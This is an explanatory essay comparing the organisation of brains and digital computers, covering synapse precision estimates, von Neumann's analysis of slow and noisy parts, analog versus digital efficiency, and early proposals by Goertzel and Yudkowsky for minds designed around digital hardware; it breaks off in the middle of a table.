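# How hardware shapes the organisation of a mind: brains and digital systems compared

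## How brains and digital computers differ as machines

A human brain and a digital computer both process information by passing electrical signals through very large numbers of small parts. In the brain these parts are neurons, cells that collect signals from other cells and, when the total is strong enough, send a brief electrical pulse (a spike) down a long fibre called the axon. The axon meets the next neuron at a junction called a synapse. Each synapse has a strength, which sets how much effect an arriving spike has, and neuroscientists widely believe that learning works by changing these strengths. A computer has a processor, which does arithmetic and logic, and a memory, which holds numbers at numbered locations for the processor to fetch. The graphics chips that run current language models are accelerators, processors that do very many simple arithmetic operations at once.

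Most people can recognise a friend's face across a street in well under a second, but they need several minutes and a sheet of paper to multiply two ten-digit numbers, and they often get it wrong. A pocket calculator does the multiplication instantly, but for decades no computer could recognise a face. A modern phone can do both, though it recognises faces differently from a brain. The phone fetches numbers from memory and performs a huge number of exact multiplications on them. The brain takes a few hundred slow, noisy steps at most, and its stored knowledge stays where it is. This difference raises the question of whether a mind on digital hardware should be organised differently from a human one.

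### Four levels of description

"Organisation" can refer to any of four levels: substrate, architecture, algorithm or behaviour. The substrate is the material and devices that carry out a computation, such as neurons or silicon transistors. The architecture is the way a system divides up and connects its processing, memory and control. A desktop computer, for example, keeps most of its memory on separate chips from its processor. The algorithm is the procedure the system follows. One can multiply 47 by 68 using long multiplication or by adding up 68 copies of 47, which gives the same answer in many more steps. Behaviour is what an observer sees, including the answer, the time taken and the kinds of mistake made. A schoolchild and a calculator can give the same answer while differing in substrate, architecture and algorithm.

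The psychologist Gary Marcus proposed similar levels of explanation in *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer* (2015). He doubted that anyone would ever connect the language of neurons directly to human behaviour, and proposed two shorter bridges instead. One would connect neurons to "computational primitives", basic operations such as building a sequence, retrieving something from memory or routing information from one place to another, and the other would connect those primitives to behaviour. He compared this to explaining a computer by connecting the physics of electrons to the microprocessor, and the microprocessor's instructions to programs.

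The argument about digital minds follows the same steps. A substrate makes some operations take more resources than others, a sensible architecture favours the operations that take fewer, and the algorithms that work well are the ones that suit the architecture. Any of these steps can fail. In particular, software can make one architecture imitate another, though with some loss of speed, so the substrate affects which architectures and algorithms are efficient but does not dictate which are possible.

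### The two machines in numbers

In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann began comparing the brain and the computer numerically. The table below compares the brain with NVIDIA's 2026 Rubin GPU in the same way.

| Quantity | Human brain | Rubin accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Number of units | about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses | 336 billion transistors, in 224 main processing blocks |
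| Time per step | about 1 millisecond at the fastest | about half a nanosecond |
| Signal speed | roughly 1 to 100 metres per second | roughly 2.5 million metres per second on the chip |
| Numerical precision | about 1 part in 100 for firing rates; 4 to 5 bits per synapse | 4 to 64 bits, as the programmer chooses |
| Storage | perhaps 50 to 60 terabytes | 288 gigabytes |
| Distance from storage to processing | under a micrometre | millimetres to centimetres |
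| Power | 10 to 20 watts | about 2,500 watts |

Most of the right-hand column comes from data sheets, but the time per step assumes a clock of about 2 gigahertz, which is usual for such chips. The signal speed follows from the roughly 400 picoseconds a signal takes to cross a millimetre of chip. For power, NVIDIA gives 40,000 of these processors for a 100-megawatt data centre tuned for energy efficiency, or 2.5 kilowatts each, counting everything in the data centre. AgentWiki's *Nvidia Vera Rubin* lists 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts for the chip alone, which is consistent with this, but it is an open wiki and so a weak source.

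### Where the brain's figures come from

The figures in the left-hand column are much less certain. The counts of neurons and synapses are the round numbers that the neurobiologist Liqun Luo gives in Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (2018). Anatomists estimate the number of neurons by counting cells in tissue samples and scaling up. Multiplying that number by the average number of connections each neuron makes, about 1,000 on Luo's figures, gives an estimate of the number of synapses, so an error in either factor affects the result. Published values for both factors vary enough that Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, designed his storage estimates to cover a wide range of each.

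The millisecond figure is an upper limit on speed. Luo bases it on the fastest neurons, which fire about 1,000 times a second, and the quickest chemical transmission across a synapse, which takes about a millisecond. A few cells with direct electrical junctions can signal faster. Most neurons are far slower, and energy measurements suggest that those in the awake human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, signal on average only a little over once per second. The signal speeds are textbook values, with the low end for thin bare axons and the high end for thick ones with a fatty insulating sheath. The precision of 1 in 100 is a best case, because a neuron's response to the same stimulus varies by a few per cent, according to Luo.

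The precision of a synapse is harder to determine because nobody can measure its strength directly. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) used electron microscope images to reconstruct a 6 × 6 × 5 micrometre block of rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories. Occasionally one axon makes two synapses on the same branch of a receiving neuron. Both synapses then have the same history of signals on the sending and receiving sides, so if learning sets strengths precisely, the two should match, and any mismatch measures the imprecision. The team used the volume of the spine head, the tiny knob on the receiving neuron that carries the synapse, as a stand-in for strength because it closely tracks other measures of strength.

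The pairs matched closely. Across 17 pairs from three rats, the typical spread within a pair was about 8 per cent of the average size, while spine heads overall ranged sixtyfold. Bartol and colleagues then calculated how many sizes an ideal observer could tell apart across that range if it had to judge correctly 69 per cent of the time, a common convention in perception research. Each distinguishable size is then about 17 per cent larger than the one below it, and log 60 divided by log 1.17 gives 26 sizes. Since 2 to the power 4.7 is about 26, each synapse can hold about 4.7 bits. A stricter threshold of 76 per cent gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits, so the choice of threshold makes little difference.

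The small sample is a more serious limitation. In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) used a different method on the same block of tissue, sorting 288 spine heads into non-overlapping bins. They found 24 sizes, give or take about five, and a capacity of between 4.1 and 4.59 bits. This is close to the first result but hardly an independent confirmation, since the tissue and several of the researchers are the same. The newer analysis also used a larger mismatch within pairs (12 per cent) and a wider range of sizes (163-fold), which shift the estimate in opposite directions. Samavat and colleagues say that their upper bound need not hold for other synapses. *Regional and LTP-Dependent Variation of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity in Rat Hippocampus* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2022) had already reported that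 capacity varies with the part of the hippocampus and with long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of synapses after strong stimulation.

The storage figure in the table is 100 trillion synapses multiplied by 4.1 to 4.7 bits each. It applies a measurement from a tiny piece of rat tissue to a whole human brain, and even if that were sound, the result would not measure how much a person can remember. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* explains that counting the possible states of a synapse gives the capacity available to an ideal observer who can inspect each one, whereas a real network must retrieve the information through spikes. The same paper also gives a reason the figure could be too low, which is that a brain can store information by changing which neurons are connected, and a count of synaptic strengths leaves that out.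 The figure could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

A single reading from a synapse is also less reliable than one from a chip, because many spikes release no transmitter at all. For a synapse that responds to one spike in ten, Bartol and colleagues calculate that it takes about 1,300 spikes to average the randomness down to the 8 per cent they observed, or nearly 22 minutes at one spike per second. For a synapse that responds half the time and receives 25 spikes per second, about six seconds is enough. A 4-bit number on the Rubin chip can take only 16 values, fewer than the synapse, but every reading gives exactly the same value.

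Power is the best-measured quantity for the brain. Researchers calculate it from how fast the brain consumes glucose and oxygen, and their estimates range from 10 to 20 watts. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of body weight and uses 20 per cent of the body's energy, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). Researchers disagree more about where that energy goes. In *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, Levy and Calvert (2021) separated the energy used for computation from the energy used for spikes and other parts of carrying signals. They estimated about 0.1 watts for computation in the cortex and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. These add up to far less than 20 watts partly because they counted only ATP, the molecule that cells make from glucose and then use for energy, and only in the cortex.

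The figure of 35 deserves some caution. A year earlier, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020) put computation at 0.2 watts and communication at a little over 20 times as much. The ratio evidently depends heavily on which processes count as "computation", and neuroscience has no settled definition of the term. But in both estimates, the cortex uses more than ten times as much energy to move signals as to combine them, and only a very different definition would reverse that.

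### Three claims about a digital mind

The argument that a digital mind should have its own organisation consists of three claims, which can be tested on the chips and language models of 2026.

The first difference is that digital hardware is strong in processing but weak in memory spread through the processor. The Rubin chip performs up to 50,000 trillion low-precision operations a second. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses handles about one signal a second, the brain performs about 100 trillion synaptic events a second, 500 times fewer. That ratio is an unreliable comparison, because the branches of a single neuron do more complex work than one multiplication. Each synapse stores a value and applies it in the same spot, so the brain has as many places for processing as it has stored values. The chip keeps its values in a separate memory, and its arithmetic units have to share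 the connection to it.

The second claim is that a digital mind will rely on long sequences of steps where a brain relies on parallel recall. The claim concerns serial depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another because each needs the result of the last. Luo's example is a tennis player who tracks a serve of up to 160 miles an hour, moves, and swings the racket within a few hundred milliseconds. At a millisecond per step, the player's brain has time for a few hundred steps in sequence, so it must do an enormous amount in parallel within each one. It manages this partly by recalling a suitable response instead of working one out, using content-addressable memory, which is searched by resemblance to a cue instead of by a numbered location. A modern chip's clock ticks some 600 million times in 300 milliseconds, which leaves time for long chains of small steps. Because the chip's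 arithmetic is exact, errors need not build up along the chain as they would in neurons. This shows that a digital mind could work through long sequences, but not whether it would do better that way than by recall.

The third claim is that a digital mind will combine exact and probabilistic parts. Brains can improve on their noisy components by averaging. As Luo explains in Nautilus, a neuron that pools 100 inputs, each good to 1 part in 100, can reach 1 part in 1,000, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of independent inputs. By the same rule, matching an ordinary 32-bit number, which distinguishes 4.2 billion values, would take almost 2 million billion neurons, about 18,000 times as many as a brain has. Neurons therefore can't do exact arithmetic on long numbers by averaging, and people do it with learned symbols and paper. A digital system can do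 it easily, but it also has to recognise faces and make guesses from poor evidence, where exactness doesn't help, so a designer has reason to give it both kinds of part. Chip designs already involve a trade-off between precision and speed. NVIDIA rates Rubin at 33 trillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers, about 1,500 times fewer than on 4-bit ones.

### Are computers still serial?

Computers are now highly parallel, so the first claim is wrong in the cruder form people often give it, that brains are parallel and computers are serial. The case for a distinct digital mind therefore can't rest on serial hardware. In 2015 Marcus called the idea of strictly serial computers "woefully out of date". Even early desktop machines ran several components at once, he pointed out, such as the disk controller and the central processor, and hardware has become steadily more parallel since, with multicore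 processors and then graphics chips. His point is even more obvious now. At its peak rate, Rubin completes more than 20 million operations per clock cycle.

The part of the claim about memory still holds, because adding arithmetic units doesn't bring the data closer to them. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures from Dally and colleagues showing that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from main memory takes about 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much. The gap is smaller on an ordinary processor, where handling each instruction takes far more energy than the addition itself, so a fetch uses only about 15 times as much energy as a complete add instruction. Accelerators remove most of that overhead, so moving data accounts for a larger share of the energy used as chips become more specialised and parallel.

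Levy and Calvert found that the cortex, like a chip, uses far more energy on communication than on computation. (Their 35 and the 64,000 measure different things and shouldn't be compared directly.) The contrast between brains and chips still holds, because they move different things. In a brain, spikes travel while the synaptic strengths stay where they are. A chip also has to move a stored number each time a calculation needs one that is not already in the small working memory beside the arithmetic units. A better version of the first claim is therefore that digital hardware does arithmetic fast, exactly and in parallel, but has a lasting weakness in moving data between where it is stored and where it is used.

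The gap between how fast chips compute and how fast they move data to and from memory will probably last, judging by the trend so far. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's graphics chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth, the amount of data per second that can move between memory and processor, rose only 17-fold. They expect the gap to keep widening. Chip makers have responded by stacking memory chips and mounting the stacks beside the processor, but a single read still takes 10 to 100 nanoseconds, or roughly 20 to 200 clock cycles. NVIDIA's Rubin has 2.8 times the bandwidth of the previous generation, at up to 22 terabytes a second. Its peak 4-bit arithmetic speed rose fivefold, if AgentWiki is correct. Even at 22 terabytes a second, the chip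 needs about 13 milliseconds to move the contents of its whole memory to the arithmetic units once. A brain doesn't need this transfer, because every synapse is already where it is used.

Cerebras and Groq tried to eliminate the distance between memory and processors by filling very large chips with both. This is about as close as mainstream digital hardware has come to spreading fast memory through the processor. Ma and Patterson think the plan was plausible a decade ago. Language models then outgrew the memory that fits on a chip, and both companies had to add external memory.

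## Von Neumann on computing with slow, noisy parts

Von Neumann compared computers and brains in *The Computer & the Brain* (1958), a short, unfinished book published the year after his death. Yale University had invited him to lecture in the spring of 1956, and he wrote most of the text while ill with bone cancer. He had helped design some of the first electronic computers, but he admitted at the outset that he was not a neurologist and described the work as speculation about how a mathematician might approach the nervous system.

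He started with the fact that a neuron either fires or does not, so a spike can stand for 1 and its absence for 0. A neuron that fires only when two spikes arrive together computes "and", while one that fires when either arrives computes "or". This simple picture made the neuron comparable to the vacuum tube and the transistor, the switching parts of the computers he knew, and gave him something to count. He thought the nervous system was digital only at first sight, and he listed complications, such as neurons with hundreds of synapses that respond to some combinations of inputs and ignore others.

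### His figures and how they have aged

| Quantity | Neuron or brain | Computer of the mid-1950s | How the comparison has aged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 0.1 to 10 milliseconds, depending on the definition | 0.1 to 1 microsecond | The computer's lead has grown to a million or more |
| Volume per part | a ten-millionth of a cubic centimetre | 10 to 100 cubic centimetres | The neuron's lead has gone |
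| Power per part | a billionth of a watt | 0.1 watts for a transistor, 5 to 10 for a tube | The neuron's lead has shrunk to about 40-fold |
| Precision | 2 to 3 decimal places | 10 to 12 decimal places | Roughly right, perhaps generous to the neuron |
| Memory | 280 billion billion bits | 100,000 to 1 million bits | The brain's figure is far too high |

Neurons were better than artificial parts by a factor of 100 million to 1 billion in both size and power use, but the artificial parts were 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. Dividing the first factor by the second, von Neumann concluded that neurons could perform about 10,000 times as many actions per second as artificial parts with the same total size or power use.

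That result has since reversed. A transistor in the Rubin chip uses about 40 times as much power as a neuron but steps about 2 million times as fast, so the same division now gives the chip an advantage of about 50,000 times. This overstates the chip's advantage, since most transistors don't switch at every tick and a neuron does far more than a switch. Von Neumann recognised the second problem and suggested counting synapses instead of neurons, which he thought would raise the number of parts by a factor of 10 to 100. With the modern figure of about 1,000 synapses per neuron, the chip's advantage falls to about 50 times.

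His estimate of the brain's memory capacity has proved the least accurate. He assumed that each of 10 billion neurons takes in about 14 bits a second, that a life lasts 2 billion seconds (a little over 60 years), and that the brain never truly erases anything. Multiplying these figures gives 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits, or 2.8 million bits for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses. Bartol and colleagues found that a synapse can store fewer than five bits. His total is some 600,000 times the 50 to 60 terabytes that their measurements suggest.

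The estimate is too high mainly because of its assumption about forgetting. In his foreword to the 2012 edition of von Neumann's book, the inventor Ray Kurzweil objected that people keep only a tiny fraction of their experience, and asked readers to recall the fifth person they passed on their last walk. Kurzweil also thought the figure of 14 bits a second was at least a thousand times too low, so correcting the input alone would push the estimate even further off. Von Neumann had calculated how much information reaches the brain in a lifetime, which is a poor measure of how much it can store.

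Von Neumann knew his evidence about memory was weak. He wrote that scientists were as ignorant of where memory resides as the Greeks who placed the mind in the diaphragm. His candidates included changes in how easily a neuron fires, changes in the connections between neurons, and loops of neurons that keep exciting one another. He doubted that loops accounted for most memory, because storing information in active parts takes so many of them. ENIAC, an early computer with 22,000 tubes, could hold only a few hundred bits that way. He left open whether the brain, like a computer, has a separate memory organ made of different parts from those that compute. His comparison therefore lacks what now looks like the most important difference between brains and computers, which is where they store information.

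### Many slow parts or a few fast ones

Von Neumann's main inference was that a designer whose parts are small, slow and use little power should run many of them at once, while a designer whose parts are large, fast and use a lot of power should use a few and keep them busy. He concluded that "large and efficient natural automata are likely to be highly parallel", while artificial ones will tend to work in sequence.

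Von Neumann's reasoning has held up better than his prediction. A large computer of his day had between 3,000 and 30,000 active parts. Transistors have since become tiny as well as fast, so by his argument a large artificial machine should now be both parallel and fast, as modern accelerators are.

Von Neumann added that serial and parallel operation are not freely interchangeable. Some steps need the results of earlier ones, so they cannot run in parallel without a different procedure. A machine that does parallel work serially must store the early results until the later ones are ready. He therefore expected artificial machines to need more memory relative to their processing than natural ones.

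His account of computer design explains where this need comes from. The analog machines of the time, such as the differential analyser, represented numbers by physical quantities like the rotation of a disk. They had as many adding and integrating devices as the problem required, and the connections between the devices expressed the problem. A digital computer typically had one device for each basic operation and reused it, so it needed a separate memory to hold intermediate results. The main memory was already slower than the processor, with access times usually five to ten times those of the fastest storage. The need to fetch numbers from memory first arose because parts were scarce. Chips now have thousands of arithmetic units, but they still have to fetch numbers because they reuse each unit for many different ones.

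### Why low precision rules out long calculations

Neurons signal the strength of a stimulus by how often they fire, usually between 50 and 200 times a second in the cases von Neumann considered. He estimated that this allows a precision of two to three decimal places at most. But the code tolerates errors well, because a missing spike barely changes the frequency, whereas losing a digit from a written number can turn it into nonsense. Von Neumann described this as a trade of arithmetical precision for logical reliability.

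The low precision puzzled von Neumann because engineers needed so much more. Their measurements were rarely better than 1 part in 1,000, yet they built computers that worked to 12 decimal places. He gave two reasons why computers needed this precision, both due to the length of their calculations.

The first reason is that small random errors accumulate. After N operations, their combined size has grown by a factor of roughly the square root of N. This alone would not justify 12 decimals. A computer performing one operation every 20 microseconds for 48 hours completes about 10 billion operations, which multiplies the error by about 100,000 and leaves about seven of the 12 digits correct.

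Amplification does much more damage, because later steps can enlarge the errors from earlier ones. If each step enlarges an error by 5 per cent, 425 steps multiply it by a billion. A calculation that starts with 12 correct digits then ends with three.

In the same calculation for a neuron, an error that starts at 1 part in 100 takes 10,000 steps to grow as large as the quantity itself if errors accumulate randomly, but only about 95 if the error is amplified by 5 per cent at each step. Von Neumann reasoned that controlling a body's temperature, pressures and chemistry must involve complicated arithmetic, which, judging by all experience with computers, would need 10 or 12 decimals. Neurons can't provide that precision, so he concluded that the brain must use procedures with less "logical depth", his term for serial depth. His example was the retina, which substantially reorganises an image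 in three successive synapses.

Slowness, like low precision, limits how many steps a brain can run in sequence, and a digital mind escapes both limits. In their foreword to the 2000 edition, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland present von Neumann's case as a joint argument from speed and accuracy, since a brain has no time for thousands of steps in the blink of an eye. Von Neumann himself based the conclusion about depth mainly on precision.

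### The brain's own language

Von Neumann concluded from this that the brain's language is not the language of mathematics. The idea depends on what programmers then called a short code. Alan Turing had shown in 1937 that one computing machine can imitate another by reading instructions written for the second machine and translating each into its own operations. An observer who saw only the instructions would learn little about the machine carrying them out, because a single instruction might set off a long and complicated process.

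Von Neumann suggested that human mathematics may be a code of this kind, a secondary language built on the one the nervous system uses. He thought the familiar forms of logic and mathematics might be historical accidents, like Greek and Sanskrit. A person who writes out a proof in 50 lines follows a long sequence of exact steps, but the neurons don't necessarily take the same steps in the same order, and whatever they do must work with few stages and low precision.

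This rules out some forms the primary language could take but doesn't identify it. Von Neumann's only positive suggestion was that statistical relations between the spike trains of different nerve fibres might carry information, in addition to the frequencies of the spikes. The Churchlands made the more definite proposal that a huge array of synaptic strengths transforms thousands or millions of firing rates into a new pattern of firing rates in a single parallel step. They warned that such models are crude approximations, since real synapses and neurons behave in more varied ways.

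### Reliable results from unreliable parts

The argument against long calculations applies only if nothing corrects the errors. Von Neumann (1952) had already studied how a machine could correct them in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, which he gave as five lectures at the California Institute of Technology and published in 1956. He treated error as part of the process, as important to a machine's design as the intended logic, while most engineers regarded it as an accident to eliminate.

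One of his remedies is a majority vote among three copies of a circuit that outputs 0 or 1. A voter passes on whichever answer at least two copies give. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and the voter outputs the opposite of what it should with probability e.

Exactly two copies are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p), and all three with probability p³. The majority is therefore wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. The final output is wrong in two cases: the majority is wrong and the voter works, or the majority is right and the voter fails. Adding the probabilities of those cases gives the new error:

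p′ = e + (1 − 2e)(3p² − 2p³)

If p and e are both 0.01, the majority is wrong with probability 0.000298 and the final error is 0.01029. This is slightly worse than the error of a single copy, because the final error can't fall below the voter's own error rate.

A signal that passes through 100 parts in a row, each with a 1 per cent chance of flipping it, comes out wrong 43 per cent of the time, which is little better than tossing a coin. If each part instead takes a majority vote of three independent copies of the signal, the error rate settles at about 1.03 per cent, however long the chain is.

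Voting can preserve a signal only if the voter's own failure rate, e, is low enough. If d is the margin by which a copy beats a coin toss, so that d = ½ − p, the formula becomes d′ = (1 − 2e)(1.5d − 2d³). When d is small, the last term hardly matters, so the vote multiplies the margin by 1.5 and the voter's failures multiply it by 1 − 2e. The margin can recover only if 1.5(1 − 2e) is greater than 1, which requires e to be below 1/6, or about 16.7 per cent. Above that threshold, repeated voting pushes every signal towards a coin toss, no matter how good the copies were at the start.

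Even below the threshold, this scheme uses an enormous number of parts. Three copies fail independently only if they do not share faulty inputs, so each needs three copies of its own inputs, and so on back through the machine. Ten stages then need 3¹⁰, or 59,049, copies of the first stage. Von Neumann's alternative, multiplexing, sends each signal along a bundle of many lines. The bundle counts as 1 if nearly all its lines are active and as 0 if nearly none are. When a bundle drifts towards the middle, a "restoring organ" pushes it back to the nearer extreme.

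Von Neumann was not satisfied with his scheme for computing with unreliable parts as an account of the brain. Warren McCulloch, who had earlier worked with Walter Pitts on describing idealised neurons as logical devices, recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann had to assume better neurons than he could expect in a real brain. McCulloch thought part of the answer was that real neurons can compute more complicated functions than simple thresholds allow.

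The voting formula assumes correct wiring, but Shannon (1958), the founder of information theory, pointed out that neurons seem unreliable in the details of their connections as well as in their operation. He also noted that brains go on working remarkably well after losing large amounts of tissue.

The general lesson about parallel hardware has held up better. Gács (1986) stated that reliable computation with unreliable components requires massive parallelism, and that even temporarily stored information decays unless the machine actively maintains it. Noise is therefore a reason for a brain to use many parts at once, independent of their slowness. A digital chip's transistors very rarely fail, so it can use most of them for additional calculations.

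### Where analog is cheaper and where digital is

Voting improves accuracy by using extra parts, but a designer can also choose how to represent the numbers. In an analog machine, a physical quantity such as a current represents the whole number, and adding two numbers can be as simple as joining two wires. A digital adder has to apply rules for sums and carries at every digit. The National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2012) describes this advantage of analog computing as the use of functions that the physics of the devices already provides.

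Analog machines lose their advantage as the required precision rises. Von Neumann noted that the best mechanical analog machines reached a precision of 1 part in 10,000 to 100,000, and that a further tenfold gain was impossible with the technology of the day. Going from 12 to 13 decimals on a digital machine usually took only about 8 per cent more equipment.

The difference comes from noise. Each extra bit of precision in an analog signal requires halving the noise, which takes about four times the energy by the square-root rule for averaging. A digital adder needs roughly one more stage of the same size for each extra bit.

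Suppose that a 4-bit addition takes 1 unit of energy in analog form and 20 units in digital form. At 12 bits, the digital adder is three times as long and uses 60 units. The analog adder's energy use quadruples with each of the eight extra bits, reaching 4⁸, or 65,536 units. The two methods use the same amount of energy somewhere between 6 and 7 bits. The starting figure of 20 is arbitrary, but raising it to 200 would move the crossing point only to between 8 and 9 bits.

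A designer can do better than either by splitting the 12-bit number across three analog wires that carry 4 bits each. The basic additions then take 3 units, plus whatever is needed to handle carries and clean up noise. In *Analog Versus Digital*, Sarpeshkar (1998) argued more generally that the most efficient computation combines analog and digital, with the information spread over many wires and an optimal signal-to-noise ratio on each.

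The digital part of the mixture cleans up the signal. A circuit can restore a 4-bit analog signal by moving it to the nearest of 16 allowed levels, which removes the accumulated noise as long as the signal has not drifted by more than half the spacing between levels. Restoring the signal too often wastes energy. If it is restored too seldom, every analog stage has to be extremely quiet, which also takes a lot of energy.

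A simple example shows why an intermediate interval between restorations is best. Suppose an analog stage uses 1 unit of resources if its signal is restored immediately, and each restoration uses 25. Over n stages the noise grows by the square root of n, so each stage must be quieter by that factor and needs n units, plus 25/n for its share of the restoration. The total per stage is 26 units when the signal is restored after every stage, slightly more than 100 when it is restored after every 100 stages, and lowest, at 10 units, when it is restored after every fifth.

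Sarpeshkar thought the brain probably works in a similar way, and that this was an underappreciated reason it could run on 12 watts, by his estimate. The anatomy fits reasonably well. A neuron combines its inputs in a graded, analog way and sends a spike of standard size, which the axon renews along the way. Von Neumann had also described processes in the body that alternate between analog and digital forms, as when spikes make a muscle contract and the contraction triggers new spikes.

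Later work supports the claims about efficiency more clearly than the explanation of the brain. In *Analog synthetic biology*, Sarpeshkar (2014) extended the analysis to the chemistry of living cells and found analog computation much more efficient there, even at fairly high precision. The precision at which digital becomes more efficient therefore depends heavily on the medium. However, this support is theoretical and comes from the same researcher. Engineers at Columbia built a chip that combines analog and digital computation differently. As Columbia University's *Back to analog computing* explains, an analog circuit can produce a quick estimate for a digital circuit to refine, so the digital circuit can skip its first rounds of work.

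Researchers still describe the brain in different ways. The Churchlands called it a massively parallel analog machine, and MacLennan, quoted in Communications of the ACM, describes it in almost the same way but adds "low-precision". Neither gives the digital element as much weight as Sarpeshkar does. Energy measurements also complicate Sarpeshkar's explanation of the brain's efficiency. If Levy and Calvert are right that the cortex uses far more energy to send signals than to combine them, low-energy analog arithmetic can account for only a small part of that efficiency, and Sarpeshkar's argument about how much information to put on each wire is more important.

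## Early proposals to design a mind for digital hardware

Von Neumann explained why brains and computers calculate differently, but he did not describe a mind that would suit a computer. Two AI researchers tried to design one around 2000. Ben Goertzel, a former mathematics lecturer, helped found Webmind Inc. in 1997 to build a thinking program on networks of ordinary PCs, but the company collapsed before finishing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, circulated a long, purely theoretical paper in 2002 that included a few pages on how the differences between neurons and processors should change a mind's design.

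### Why Goertzel settled for PCs

Goertzel at first assumed that he would need special hardware. *Webmind's Digital Environment*, an unpublished manuscript he wrote with his father Ted, describes his search for it. He considered a biological computer that would grow its own memory and processing as it thought, but decided that the technology was at least a couple of decades away. He then tried two supercomputers. A Cray at the University of Nevada could perform many operations at once only if they were all the same, which suited mathematics better than it suited a mind. A Connection Machine in Australia let each processor do its own work, but it was awkward to program and not much faster than a network of good PCs.

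By the mid-1990s, networks of PCs were outperforming supercomputers that cost millions of dollars. Goertzel's explanation was that the mass market for PCs paid for their engineering. He gave up on brain-like machines because they were expensive and inconvenient, though he still thought they were better in principle. He called the standard computer design, with its separate processor and memory, "patently ill-suited" to AI.

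Goertzel believed that a mind is a pattern of organisation that could in principle arise in either a brain or a computer, but he thought the hardware mattered a great deal in practice. He wrote that Webmind would have been similar in the abstract on a mainframe or a brain-like supercomputer, but "different in almost every detail".

He also thought hardware had influenced which theories of mind researchers took seriously. Rule-based AI, which tries to reproduce reasoning with explicit logical rules, suited serial computers, and he doubted it would have become important if most computers had been parallel. Nobody can test that claim, but it is a useful warning that an approach can succeed because it suits the available machines.

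### Fitting a mind onto a few processors

Webmind was a large network of nodes, which stood for things like documents, series of numbers and concepts. Links recorded the relationships between nodes, and small programs moved around the network creating new links. Goertzel wrote in *WebMind*, a company white paper from the late 1990s, that each node would ideally run on its own processor. He judged this impractical because massively parallel machines were far less efficient than networks of the best serial ones.

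The nodes therefore had to take turns. The system grouped them into "pods", each running on a single processor, and gave more processor time to the nodes it rated as important. A brain does not need to schedule its neurons this way, because they can all work at once.

The speed of the connections between machines also determined which machines could form a single mind. Goertzel thought Ethernet was fast enough for several machines in an office to act as one mind, but that the Internet was too slow, so Webminds in different offices would exchange questions and answers as separate people do. He expected this boundary to move as networks got faster.

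The hardware's clearest effect was on memory. In the white paper, Goertzel criticised existing software for separating stored data from the programs that search it, and said that Webmind would make data "come alive and study itself". But the later design in *The Webmind AI Engine* (Goertzel, 2001) had a large, static database of every node and link the system had ever held. A separate server moved items from the database into an active area when they became relevant. The brain-inspired design therefore had much the same split between memory and processing that Goertzel disliked in ordinary computers.

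### What Goertzel meant by a digital mind

In 2001, Goertzel wanted Webmind to be a mind that knew it was digital and took advantage of the fact. He had no interest in simulating a human mind. The advantages he named included very fast, accurate arithmetic and a complete record of the system's perceptions and actions. A later version would understand its own source code well enough to improve it. The white paper adds hundreds or thousands of simultaneous trains of thought, which Goertzel presented as beyond a human mind.

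Most of these advantages were still plans. Goertzel reported in 2001 that the current version was probably too slow and used too much memory to run all of its thinking processes fully, and that the team had not tested all of them in realistic situations. The white paper's claims need even more caution because it promoted a product. For example, it reports that in the company's own tests, adding news text raised Webmind's accuracy in predicting the Dow Jones's direction from 63.5 to 90 per cent.

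Goertzel's account of how the work changed is more informative. He wrote that as the design matured, analogies with the human brain influenced it less and the realities of computer hardware influenced it more. His account covers only one unfinished project, but he had started out wanting a brain-like machine.

### Yudkowsky's argument from speed

Yudkowsky argued more fully for such a redesign in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, published as a book chapter in 2007. He divided a mind into five levels: code (or neurons, in a brain), senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. The argument about hardware belongs to the code level.

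Like Luo in the tennis example, he argued that neurons are so slow that a brain has to work in parallel. He put their limit at about 200 spikes a second, which allows fewer than 200 sequential steps for anything a person does in under a second. If PCs ran at 200 steps a second instead of 2 billion, he wrote, they too would need 100 trillion processors to do anything interesting in real time. On this view, the brain's design is poor evidence that parallel methods are best on much faster hardware.

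Yudkowsky's main example was memory association, in which a sight or a word brings a related memory to mind. Because neurons both store and process information, a brain could in principle compare a cue with all its memories at once. He said there was no particular evidence that it does, and offered the idea only as a plausible example of a massively parallel process.

A computer with a few processors can easily run long sequences of steps, but it can't make all those comparisons at once. A programmer could write the fastest possible version of the full comparison or find a different way to retrieve memories. Yudkowsky explored the second option, though he thought it was riskier and might not work. He asked what memory association would look like if it had evolved on computer hardware.

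### Measuring distance in clock ticks

Yudkowsky also compared how long each kind of system waits for information from its own distant parts. He used a quantity called S from *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999), a review of the physical limits on very large computing systems. S is the shortest time a signal needs to travel between the most distant parts of a system, divided by the length of one clock tick. Brains have no central clock, so for a brain the tick is the shortest interval between a neuron's spikes, which is 5 milliseconds at 200 spikes a second.

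The table below gives S for a distance of 15 centimetres in the brain and a 2-gigahertz processor. The 50-microsecond figure for a message between two PCs is illustrative.

| System | One tick | Delay | S |
|---|---|---|---|
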